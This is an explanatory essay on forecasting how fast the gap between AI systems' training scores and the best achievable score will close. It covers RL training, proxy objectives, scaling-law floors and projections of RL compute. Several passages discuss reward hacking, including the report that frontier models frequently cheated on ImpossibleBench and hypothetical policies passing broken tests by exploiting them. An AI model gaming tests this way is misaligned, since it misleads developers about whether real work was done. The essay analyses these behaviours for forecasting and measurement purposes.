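# Forecasting how fast the slack in AI training objectives will close

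## What slack in a training objective is and why its future matters

Developers train an AI system by adjusting it to score well on a measurable quantity, the training objective. Slack is the difference between the best achievable value of that objective and the value the trained system reaches. If a coding model passes the tests on 70 of 100 tasks, and passing all 100 is possible, its slack is 30 percentage points. Forecasting slack means estimating how fast that difference will shrink as developers use more computing power, better methods and more training tasks. The forecast matters mostly because training objectives are incomplete proxies for what people want, and the theoretical results about the harm this can do describe systems with little slack left.

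### From one attempt to a weight update

A large language model goes through two broad stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Then, in reinforcement learning (RL) post-training, it attempts tasks, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those with higher rewards. Both stages change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its policy, which is the probability it gives to each output in each situation.

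Some AI training tasks require the model to fix a bug in an open-source program. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, describe such tasks and compare them to SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of test problems. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains how those problems are scored. The model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. It reads files, makes edits and submits a changed program. One complete attempt is called a rollout, and the simulated workspace, with its tools and automatic grader, is called an environment. The grader runs tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. The attempt counts only if every test passes. The training loop in *CUA-SWE* (2026), which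 covers software repair by models that also operate the program on screen, is equally strict and gives zero if compilation fails or any requirement is unmet.

It is hard to tell from a single score which habits to strengthen, so a common algorithm compares attempts at the same task. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it for the model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with 16 attempts per question. Each attempt gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 bug fixes pass and a pass earns 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. The weight update then makes the outputs in the passing attempts more probable and those in the failing attempts less probable, with a limit on how much a single update can change these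 probabilities. Over 10,400 training steps, the score of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

If all 16 attempts get the same score, the scores don't distinguish good approaches from bad ones, and Barber and Denain note that the model then learns nothing from the task. (The formula in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) has a small constant in the divisor, which keeps the division defined in such cases, and the advantages come out as zero.) The grader also scores only the final result. In *CUA-SWE*, a successful repair reinforces every step that led to it, so a pointless detour in a passing attempt is reinforced as much as the edit that fixed the bug.

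### The definition

Write π for the policy and J(π) for the value of the training objective under that policy. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define J(π) as the expected return: the total reward in an attempt, averaged over all the attempts the policy might make, with later rewards usually counting for a little less. Write J* for the highest value that J can take. Then

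slack = J* − J(π).

For the bug-fixing task, J(π) is the pass rate. With 4 passes in 16, the estimate is 0.25, and if J* is 1 the slack is 0.75. J* may well be lower than 1, since a faulty test can reject correct fixes. It also depends on what "best achievable" means, which can range from the best conceivable policy to the best that one training recipe would reach. Pretraining has slack too, but its objective is a prediction error that training is meant to lower, so the slack is the current error minus the lowest achievable error.

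### Why the gap matters when the objective is a proxy

A proxy is an objective that stands in for what people want but leaves part of it out. Unit tests are a clear example. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs) and decided whether they would accept each one. About half of the changes that had passed the automated tests would not have been merged, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Human reviewers are inconsistent, though. The same maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had in fact merged, and METR reports its scores relative to that baseline. Even so, code can clearly pass the tests without being what a maintainer wants.

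*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a simple mathematical model to show what happens if an optimizer pushes a proxy as far as it will go. In the model, people value several attributes of the world and are better off with more of any of them. The attributes draw on shared resources, so past some point more of one means less of another. The proxy covers some attributes and omits at least one, and more of a covered attribute always raises it. The optimizer continues until the proxy approaches the highest value the resources allow.

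Under these assumptions, if the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Suppose one were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free resources to raise a covered attribute, which would increase the proxy, so the optimization could not have converged.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and add that the end state may not be bad. Their stronger theorem also requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction eventually makes it infeasible or undesirable, and that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, fully optimizing any fixed proxy of this kind drives people's overall utility below any chosen level.

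The size of the loss depends heavily on the second condition. In the paper's example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best balance puts each attribute at 5, for a total of 20. Suppose the proxy covers only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can drop below zero. Fully optimizing the proxy then puts the two covered attributes at about 7.1 each and the others at zero. The total is about 14, which is a real loss but hardly a catastrophe. The unlimited losses in the theorem come from omitted attributes that can keep falling.

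Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a related conclusion by modeling an AI system that divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, only some of which its developers evaluate. The system puts less than the ideal amount of effort into the unevaluated qualities, even if it partly shares its developers' aims. The model builds on a 1991 result in economics by Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. An unevaluated quality could still improve throughout training while falling short of the ideal. Wang and Huang also concede that work on one quality often improves another, so unevaluated qualities can benefit from effort spent on evaluated ones.

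Both models assume that the optimizer has finished its job. Real systems have not, and slack measures how much of the job remains.

### Ten units of effort

A toy case shows what can happen along the way. A policy has 10 units of effort for each programming task. It spends 4 on correct behaviour and 3 on readable code, and wastes 3, say on reopening files it has already read. Only correct behaviour earns reward, at one point per unit of effort, so the best possible score is 10. Suppose people value correctness multiplied by readability, because they have little use for correct code that nobody can read and none for readable code that does not work.

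| Stage | Correct behaviour (rewarded) | Readable code (unrewarded) | Wasted | Slack | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| All waste recovered | 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 21 |
| One more unit of reward | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 16 |
| Proxy fully optimized | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Better optimization can first raise correct behaviour from 4 to 7 without reducing anything else. After that, each further unit of correct behaviour takes away a unit of readability. Whether this trade does harm depends on how people value the two. If they cared only about the sum, the trade would make no difference, because the total would stay at 10. For the trade to do harm, there must be some form of diminishing returns, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a condition of that sort to specify which cases their stronger theorem covers.

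Slack and waste are therefore different. Waste is effort that a policy can recover without giving up anything of value. At the start the policy wastes 3 units but has a slack of 6, because the best possible score also counts the 3 units now going into readable code. In this example, it is good news if slack is forecast to halve from 6 to 3, since removing the waste would achieve that, but halving it again would take effort away from readable code.

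Karwowski and colleagues explain the same turn geometrically. They treat each policy as a point inside a many-sided solid, whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each situation. In the interior, moving straight towards a higher proxy score also raises the true objective, as long as the directions that increase the two are less than 90 degrees apart. Once the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to bend and follow that face, which may lower the true objective. In their experiments on small artificial worlds with randomly drawn rewards, the true objective rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The turn was therefore common, though still in a minority of cases, and these worlds, which included grids and random trees, are very different from language models.

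The toy case is also too simple in putting all the free gains first. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and the right format, and the model began mixing English and Chinese in its reasoning. For the later DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language and found that this slightly lowered performance. Neither model was close to a perfect score, so at least for that amount of training, correctness already traded off against readability while plenty of slack remained.

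### Bounded and open-ended rewards

The proof about omitted attributes assumes a proxy that always rewards more of what it measures, but a pass-or-fail reward stops increasing once the tests pass. Suppose the tests in the ten-unit case pass as soon as correct behaviour reaches 6 units. After the policy recovers 2 of its wasted units, it passes every time and its slack is zero, yet 1 unit is still wasted and readable code keeps all 3 of its units. Training doesn't change the policy further, because 16 passes out of 16 produce no update.

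If the pass mark is 8 instead, the policy has to recover all of its waste and then take a unit from readable code before it can pass. Zero slack on a bounded reward means that the policy passes, and whether it had to sacrifice anything depends on the pass mark. The score also does not show how much waste is left. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout training, under a reward that did not penalize length. DeepSeek attributes the growth to useful habits such as checking work and trying alternatives. That may be right, but a pass-or-fail score cannot separate the tokens that helped from those that did not.

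Profit and the running speed of a program are open-ended rewards. They have no pass mark, so any improvement earns more reward, and only the available resources limit the best achievable score. The pressure to improve continues after the waste has run out, which in the toy case means past 7 and towards 10. A forecast of low slack is therefore more worrying for a trading system rewarded in proportion to profit than for a bug fixer with a modest pass mark. A large collection of pass-or-fail tasks of rising difficulty falls between the two. Each task stops exerting pressure once the policy passes it every time, but the average score can keep rising until the policy does so on the hardest task.

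Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's bleak result also assumes that the proxy never changes. They show that people can keep gaining from an optimizer that wastes nothing if they revise the proxy often enough to cover whatever currently matters most to them and the optimizer moves slowly compared with the revisions. Developers do change their training objectives, and forecasters disagree about what that will do to slack. Some expect saturation, with more compute, better exploration and richer environments bringing policies' scores so close to the best achievable that further training on the same tasks barely raises them. Others expect developers to keep making the objectives harder, so that the gap persists while the systems grow more capable.

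## Choosing which gap to forecast

One forecaster can expect saturation and another a lasting gap, and both can be right about the same model, if the first compares its score with the highest its training recipe could reach and the second compares it with a perfect score. Anyone forecasting slack therefore has to define "best achievable" before giving dates, and specify the tasks, the unit of measurement, and how long the model may think during the test. Changing any of these can turn a small gap into a large one without any change in the model.

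### One policy, four gaps

A hypothetical benchmark has 1,000 coding tasks. The tests for 300 of them are broken and reject every correct solution, but a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs would still pass. The tests for the other 700 are sound. A policy passes 630 tasks, all with genuine solutions. Its developer estimates that the current training recipe would level off at 650 with unlimited compute. A competitor's larger model passes 680, also with genuine solutions.

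| Reference point | Passes | Gap from 630 | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of the current recipe | 650 | 20 | 97% |
| Best policy known | 680 | 50 | 93% |
| Full marks for honest work | 700 | 70 | 90% |
| Maximum of the objective as written | 1,000 | 370 | 63% |

Full marks on a fixed task set is a natural choice because it doesn't change when training methods improve. But honest work can earn only 700 of the nominal 1,000 points here, and finding that out requires checking the tests. Audits of real coding benchmarks have found many broken tasks. A forecaster who skips the check would probably mistake a plateau at 700 for a weakness in training, when the policy already earns every point that honest work can earn.

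The objective as written has its maximum at 1,000, because the grader rewards a pass however the policy obtained it. This maximum is the J* in the definition of slack and the relevant reference point for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about fully optimized proxies. The last 300 passes, which require exploiting broken tests, also matter in practice. Frontier models of the time frequently cheated on *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a set of coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, and stronger models generally did so more often. In the invented set, any score above 700 proves that the policy exploits broken tests, but a policy that scores below 700 may exploit them too. For example, 630 passes could be 560 honest ones and 70 exploits, which would make the gap to honest full marks 140 rather than 70.

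Developers can estimate the recipe's ceiling by fitting a curve that flattens out to results from their own training runs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) defines the ceiling for a fixed model and fixed training data, and its experiments show how easily the ceiling moves. For an 8-billion-parameter model learning to solve maths problems, computing the final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. For a policy with a pass rate of 0.50, the gap would have grown from 2 points to 11 without the policy getting any worse. Allowing longer attempts during training also raised the ceiling. These gains don't simply add up, though. Once the other improvements were in place, the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model.

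The ceiling is also uncertain. Khatri and colleagues found a margin of ±0.02 from three repeats of the same run, which on 1,000 tasks is 20 tasks either way. If the ceiling of 650 in the example were equally uncertain, the gap of 20 could be anything from zero to 40.

The great advantage of using the best known policy as the target is that someone has already reached it. But except in the few games whose best play is known, it is only a lower bound on what is possible, and it can change with every release. A smaller model may also be unable to match it. Khatri and colleagues trained a larger model that had a much higher performance ceiling than their 8-billion-parameter one and overtook it with a sixth of the RL compute.

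The ceiling is the right comparison for forecasting when further training with the current recipe will stop producing gains. It is a poor guide to how much more pressure the proxy will come under, because a policy at its ceiling of 650 is still 350 passes short of the maximum as written, and a policy trained with the next recipe may gain some of those passes.

The tasks have to stay fixed too, but they often change during training. The recipe that Khatri and colleagues recommend permanently drops a problem once the model's pass rate on it reaches 0.9, because easy problems contribute little to learning. Suppose the developer in the example drops 600 tasks that the policy always passes. It passes 30 of the remaining 400, so the pass rate in training falls from 63% to 7.5% even though the policy hasn't changed. Measuring progress on a fixed set of held-out problems avoids this. Khatri and colleagues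 use 1,000 such problems, with 16 attempts at each.

### The floor under the pretraining loss

Pretraining has no full marks, so its reference point has to be an estimate from the start. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Its unit is the nat. No predictor can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted their final losses with the formula

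L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor and should correspond to the entropy of natural text, meaning the unpredictability that remains however good the predictor is. The term A/N^α is the penalty for finite size, since even a perfectly trained model with N parameters falls short of the ideal. The term B/D^β is the penalty for finite training, on a sample of text and for a limited number of steps. A, B, α and β are constants that come out of the fit. Everything above E is reducible in principle, so the slack is A/N^α + B/D^β.

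The best-known model in the paper, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which give

- size: 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 ≈ 0.083
- training: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.163

The slack is therefore about 0.25 nats, and the predicted loss is 1.94. Since e^(−0.25) is about 0.78, on geometric average Chinchilla gives the actual next token 78% of the probability an ideal predictor would.

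Two years later, a team at Epoch AI checked the fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 data points from a figure in the original paper and fitted the same formula again. Their main fit uses 240 of them and leaves out five outliers, models trained on very little text for their size, but they also reported what happens with the outliers included. Putting Chinchilla's size and token count into each version of the formula gives the following, in nats:

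| Constants | E | Size term | Training term | Slack | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as published | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| 2022, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 0.23 | 1.92 |
| 2024 refit | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.16 | 1.97 |
| 2024 refit with outliers | 1.89 | 0.084 | 0.041 | 0.12 | 2.01 |

Switching from the published constants to the main refit barely changes the predicted loss, but it shrinks the slack by more than a third because it raises the estimated floor. Nearly all of the change in slack is in the training term, so the refit also halves the estimate of what a 70-billion-parameter model could gain from unlimited data, from about 0.16 nats to about 0.08.

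The original fit had two problems. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 distorted the predictions, and the original team confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over data points instead of summing them. The early stop also made the confidence intervals too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. A narrow published interval is therefore weak evidence that a fitted constant is right.

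The refit estimates E with a standard error of 0.03, about a fifth of the slack it implies, assuming the formula is correct. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula's predictions get worse as the compute gap widens between the runs used to fit it and the runs it predicts. E is the most extreme extrapolation, because it is the loss at infinite model size and infinite data. For a model like Chinchilla, a forecast of pretraining slack should probably give a range at least as wide as 0.12 to 0.23 nats to account for uncertainty about E alone.

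### Percentage points, odds and nines

Comparing pass rates in percentage points is misleading near 0% and 100%. Two common alternatives, for a pass rate p, are the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the logarithm of the number of passes per failure, and the "number of nines", −log₁₀(1 − p), which counts how many times the error rate has fallen tenfold.

| Pass rate | Slack in points | Log-odds | Nines |
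|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | −4.6 | 0.004 |
| 10% | 90 | −2.2 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 50 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 99% | 1 | 4.6 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 6.9 | 3 |

The step from 99% to 99.9% is only 0.9 percentage points, but in log-odds it is about as large as the step from 90% to 99%, and in nines the two are equal. METR (2026), in a note on metrics of ability, points out that gaining the last five points of reliability, from 95% to 100%, can matter much more than gaining five points in the forties. Someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised cares about the number of failures, and the agent fails ten times as often at 99% as at 99.9%. Real models differ in this range. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) compared models on variants of a school maths problem that all of them appeared to have mastered. One failed 0.025% of the time and another 0.061%, about two and a half times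 as often, although their pass rates differed by less than a twentieth of a percentage point.

Percentage points understate progress when pass rates are near zero. If the pass rate on a hard task rises from 0.1% to 1%, the slack falls by less than one point, but the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains at least one pass rises from 1.6% to about 15%. This matters because a group-based algorithm gets no training signal from a pass-or-fail task unless at least one attempt passes. The log-odds rise by 2.3, while the number of nines hardly changes, so nines are useful only when pass rates are near 100%.

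The unit also affects how a forecast will look as compute grows. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) explains why with a simple model. Suppose an answer takes T tokens, all of which must be right, and a language model has a reducible loss of L on each. It gets one token right with probability e^(−L) and the whole answer right with probability e^(−LT), so when errors are rare the error rate is about LT. Halving the error rate then requires halving the loss, which takes roughly 90 times as much training compute on the 2022 Chinchilla constants, or about 50 times with the refitted exponents. Going from 90% to 95% takes the same multiple of compute as going from 99% to 99.5%, so the same progress appears to slow almost to a stop when charted in percentage points but climbs steadily when charted in nines. The calculation treats tokens as independent, which they aren't,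 and it describes pretraining, so the multiples shouldn't be applied to reinforcement learning.

Fogelson and colleagues also prove a result relevant to gaps to the best policy known. If two developers' compute grows exponentially at different rates, the difference between their scores eventually shrinks to zero on any smooth score that has an upper limit and never falls as compute grows. The difference can persist or grow when measured in nines, which have no upper limit. A forecast that a model will catch up with the frontier "in the long run" on a percentage scale is therefore close to a theorem, and carries little information unless it includes a date.

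Log-odds and nines can also mislead, because both assume that 100% is attainable. In the coding example, suppose the policy improves from 630 honest passes to 690. Over all 1,000 tasks, the log-odds go from 0.5 to 0.8, which looks like modest progress. Over the 700 sound tasks, they go from 2.2 to 4.2, because failures have dropped from 70 to 10. Forecasters therefore need to remove the broken tasks before converting the score. For most purposes it seems best to state the gap in points or tasks, since those are the units of the reward, and to add the ratio of failures when the score is near 0% or 100%.

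### How long the model may think

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and agents take many actions before they submit, so their scores depend on how many tokens the test allows. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the budget per task from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software engineering performance by about 25%. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. If a model's score is still rising when it reaches the token limit, that score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

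The token budget can even change the trend. AISI estimates the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For models released over the past year, the growth trend in this length was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. Forecasters who extrapolate from the same models at different budgets would get different dates.

For slack, it matters whether the test budget falls within the range used in training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) imagines a model whose training attempts never exceeded 100,000 tokens of reasoning. The model may improve with more tokens only up to 100,000, as Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 did. Or it may keep improving at a million tokens and beyond, which he calls "compute extrapolation". He believes that laboratories began to master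 this only within the past year or so, and perhaps only in some domains. He draws the line between the two ranges at the per-task compute below which 99% of all training compute was spent, so that one extremely long training attempt doesn't move it.

Suppose the policy in the coding example trained with at most 100,000 tokens per attempt, and that its 630 passes and the ceiling of 650 both refer to that budget. With 20,000 tokens it might pass only 560. The extra 70 failures come from the smaller budget, and restoring the full budget would remove them without more training. With a million tokens, a policy without compute extrapolation would still pass about 630, but a policy with it might pass 665, which is 15 more than the ceiling. Subtracting 665 from 650 doesn't give a meaningful gap, because the ceiling applies only to attempts of up to 100,000 tokens. Developers generally don't publish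 how much compute their training attempts used, which makes it harder for forecasters outside the laboratory to compare results at the same budget.

If training rewards only a single final submission, a test that allows retries will understate the slack in that objective. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit answers repeatedly. In some runs, they told the model after each submission whether it was correct and stopped at the first success. Repeated submission improved results on all five benchmarks where they studied it. Such a test is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but it measures something closer to "solved at least once in several tries" than to success on a single final submission.

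METR lists several ways to turn a rising curve into one number. An evaluator can report the score at a fixed budget, the score where the curve flattens, or the budget needed to reach a fixed score. The second is undefined if the curve never flattens, and the third is infinite if the model can't reach the score. A fixed budget avoids both problems but can become too small as models change. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance levelled off past some number of tokens in every release period it covers, and that the largest useful budget grew over time. A budget large enough for today's model may therefore be too small for next year's, which would make the newer model's gap look larger than it is. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets and comparing generations at matched ones, which is the safest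 approach for a forecast covering several years.

### A checklist for stating the gap

- **Tasks.** Name a frozen set that stays out of training, and say how many of its tasks an honest solution can pass.
- **Reference point.** Give its value, its date and its margin of error, and say whether it counts exploits.
- **Score.** Count honest passes and exploits separately.
- **Unit.** Use tasks or percentage points, with the ratio of failures if the score is near 0% or 100%. For pretraining loss, use nats above a stated floor.
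- **Budget.** State the tokens, attempts and feedback allowed, use the same ones for the score and the reference point, and say how they compare with training if anyone knows.

A checkable forecast for the coding example might be: "By the end of 2027, the developer's best model will honestly pass at least 690 of the 700 sound tasks, with one submission per task, no feedback from the grader and at most 100,000 tokens per attempt." That result would cut the gap to honest full marks from 70 tasks to 10 or fewer. Passes on the 300 broken tasks would need a separate forecast.

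## Projecting the compute spent on reinforcement learning

Whether a coding policy can go from 630 honest passes to 690 by the end of 2027 depends partly on how much more RL training its developer can pay for. Compute is the amount of arithmetic used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is probably the easiest input to project, since chips and budgets limit it. RL compute grew extremely fast in 2024 and 2025, but from a very small base, and that growth has to slow once RL takes up a large part of the training budget. We can't easily tell when this will happen, because the developers with the largest budgets publish almost nothing about how they divide their compute.

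### The forecast of May 2025

In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI sketched two phases of growth in RL compute. If developers repeated the jump between two OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o3, RL compute would grow about tenfold every three to five months until it caught up with the largest training budgets, perhaps within a year. It would then grow only as fast as total training compute, which was increasing about fourfold a year.

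You took the size of that jump from a chart OpenAI showed when it launched o3. The chart plotted scores on the AIME mathematics competition against training compute, and o3 had ten times the compute of o1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. The presenters didn't say whether the axis measured RL compute or all training compute. You concluded that it was almost certainly RL compute, because an early version of o1 with 10,000 times less compute than o3 still scored around 25%, which would be unlikely for a model with so little training overall.

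Josh You also needed to know how much less compute RL used than the largest training runs. His colleague Ege Erdil had estimated that DeepSeek-R1, which had benchmark scores similar to o1's, used 6 × 10²³ FLOP for RL. The largest training runs exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, which left a gap of less than a thousandfold, or at most three tenfold increases. Josh You also cited Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on RL but that they were working to raise it to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

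The projection could be wrong in several ways. Developers might run short of suitable problems, or the experiments needed to make RL work might take far more compute than the final run. Progress might also continue after compute growth slows, if better data and algorithms have caused most of it.

### Two figures for DeepSeek-R1

Epoch AI's early estimate put R1's RL compute at about 20% of the compute used to pretrain its underlying model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's own figures are much lower. According to the paper *DeepSeek-R1*, the company trained R1-Zero for about 198 hours and R1 for about 80 hours, both on 512 H800 GPUs. It used another 5,000 GPU-hours to create examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate worked answers.

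- R1-Zero: 512 × 198 ≈ 101,000 GPU-hours
- R1: 512 × 80 ≈ 41,000 GPU-hours
- Both, with the examples: ≈ 147,000 GPU-hours

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts this total at about 5% of the 2.8 million GPU-hours DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. R1-Zero's training equals 3.6% of the pretraining compute, and the final R1 run equals 1.5%.

The two figures use different units, which makes the conflict worse. During RL, a model spends much of its time generating attempts, which uses less of a GPU's capacity than pretraining does. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pretraining runs at 15–35% of a chip's peak speed and RL at 5–20%, or 1–10% in their appendix. A ratio in FLOP should therefore be lower than one in GPU-hours, but Epoch AI's FLOP ratio was about four times higher.

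By a rough calculation, Erdil's early estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP was probably several times too high. An H800 peaks at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 147,000 GPU-hours would yield only 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP even at full speed. Faster 8-bit arithmetic might account for some of the difference, but RL typically runs far below peak speed. At 5–20% utilization, the two RL runs would have used 0.25–1.0 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 1–3% of V3's pretraining compute.

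### What developers have disclosed since

Most sources compare RL compute with pretraining compute rather than with total training compute. If RL compute is r times pretraining compute, the RL share of the total is r/(1 + r), so a ratio of 5% is a share of 4.8%, and a ratio of 100% is a share of 50%.

Two other models from early 2025 used very little RL compute relative to pretraining. Nvidia spent 140,000 GPU-hours on RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which Epoch AI puts at less than 1% of the pretraining compute of its base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The ratio for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning was below 0.01%. Both models had first learned from reasoning examples that other models had produced, so they are weak evidence of how much RL compute it takes to advance the frontier.

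The ratio can also rise because pretraining shrinks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. In its example, $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training buy the same performance as $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the newer reasoning training. The ratio rises from 1% to 10% while spending on post-training stays the same.

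The highest ratios come from Cursor, which makes a programming tool and trains its own coding models on top of existing ones. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company scaled RL twentyfold over its previous model, released a few months earlier, using the same pretrained base. Post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. For the next version, Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* quotes a vice president as saying that about a quarter of the training compute went into the base, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. For Composer 2.5, built on the same base, BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reports, based on a Cursor chart, that 85% of the compute was Cursor's own.

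These figures are upper bounds on RL compute, because post-training can include supervised fine-tuning, and the training Cursor added to Composer 2.5 included further pretraining (*Introducing Composer 2.5*). Cursor also started from another company's base model, which makes a high ratio easier to reach. It is now training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute, and RL's share could well be lower for that model.

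Analysts' estimates for some much larger companies are far lower. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) estimate that post-training used around 5% as much compute as pretraining for Alibaba's Qwen models, and probably under 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch. They think Google used more for Gemini 3, though still little compared with other laboratories. They also report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, so all the gains over 18 months came from post-training. That suggests OpenAI devoted a high share of its compute to RL, but they don't give a figure. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it claimed that it had used ten times as much RL compute as for Grok 3, released about five months earlier, and that its RL had reached the scale of pretraining.

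| Model | RL relative to pretraining | Unit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, early estimate | about 20% | FLOP | Epoch AI, from estimated tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.6% | GPU-hours | *DeepSeek-R1*, disclosed hours |
| R1-Zero, R1 and SFT examples | about 5% | GPU-hours | *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | under 1% | FLOP | Epoch AI, from disclosed hours |
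| Phi-4-reasoning | under 0.01% | FLOP | Epoch AI, from training details |
| o1 to o3 | unknown; RL grew 10x | probably RL compute | Epoch AI, from OpenAI's chart |
| Grok 3 to Grok 4 | near parity; RL grew 10x | not stated | xAI's launch claim |
| Qwen, January 2026 | about 5%, all post-training | compute | Kourabi and Patel, analysts' estimate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | probably under 5%, all post-training | compute | Kourabi and Patel, analysts' estimate |
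| Composer 1.5 | over 100%, all post-training | compute | Cursor |
| Composer 2 | about 300%, all of Cursor's training | compute | Particle.news, from an executive |
| Composer 2.5 | about 570%, all of Cursor's training | compute | BestHub, from a chart |

Even unusually open developers may not publish the ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model family, reports that the final RL runs of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about five days and that pretraining took most of the GPU-hours. For the updated Olmo 3.1, RL ran for four weeks on 200 GPUs, or about 134,000 GPU-hours, nearly as much as the two DeepSeek runs combined.

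OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose how many FLOP or GPU-hours they use for RL or pretraining in their flagship models, so any precise figure for RL's share is a guess. It is also unclear whether they would count failed runs, or the compute a larger model uses to generate examples for a smaller one.

You's forecast seems to have been right about the speed of the first phase, at least in the few cases with figures. Grok 4's tenfold increase took about five months, and Cursor's twentyfold increase took a few months. His prediction of convergence is only partly confirmed. Cursor has passed parity with its base models, but the prediction was about the world's largest training runs, for which the only direct evidence is xAI's claim. If the estimates for Qwen and Gemini are right, some major developers were still far from parity in January 2026.

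### When RL catches up with pretraining

The date of parity follows from three numbers. Let r be the starting ratio of RL to pretraining compute, and let RL grow by a factor g each year while pretraining grows by a factor h. The ratio then grows by g/h a year and reaches 1 after

t = ln(1/r) / ln(g/h) years.

Tenfold growth every four months is 1,000-fold growth a year. With pretraining growing fourfold, the ratio rises 250-fold a year. Starting from 1%, parity takes ln(100)/ln(250) ≈ 0.83 years, or about 10 months. Other assumptions give the following number of months:

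| Starting ratio | Tenfold every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11 | 15 | 20 |
| 1% | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 5% | 5 | 7 | 9 |

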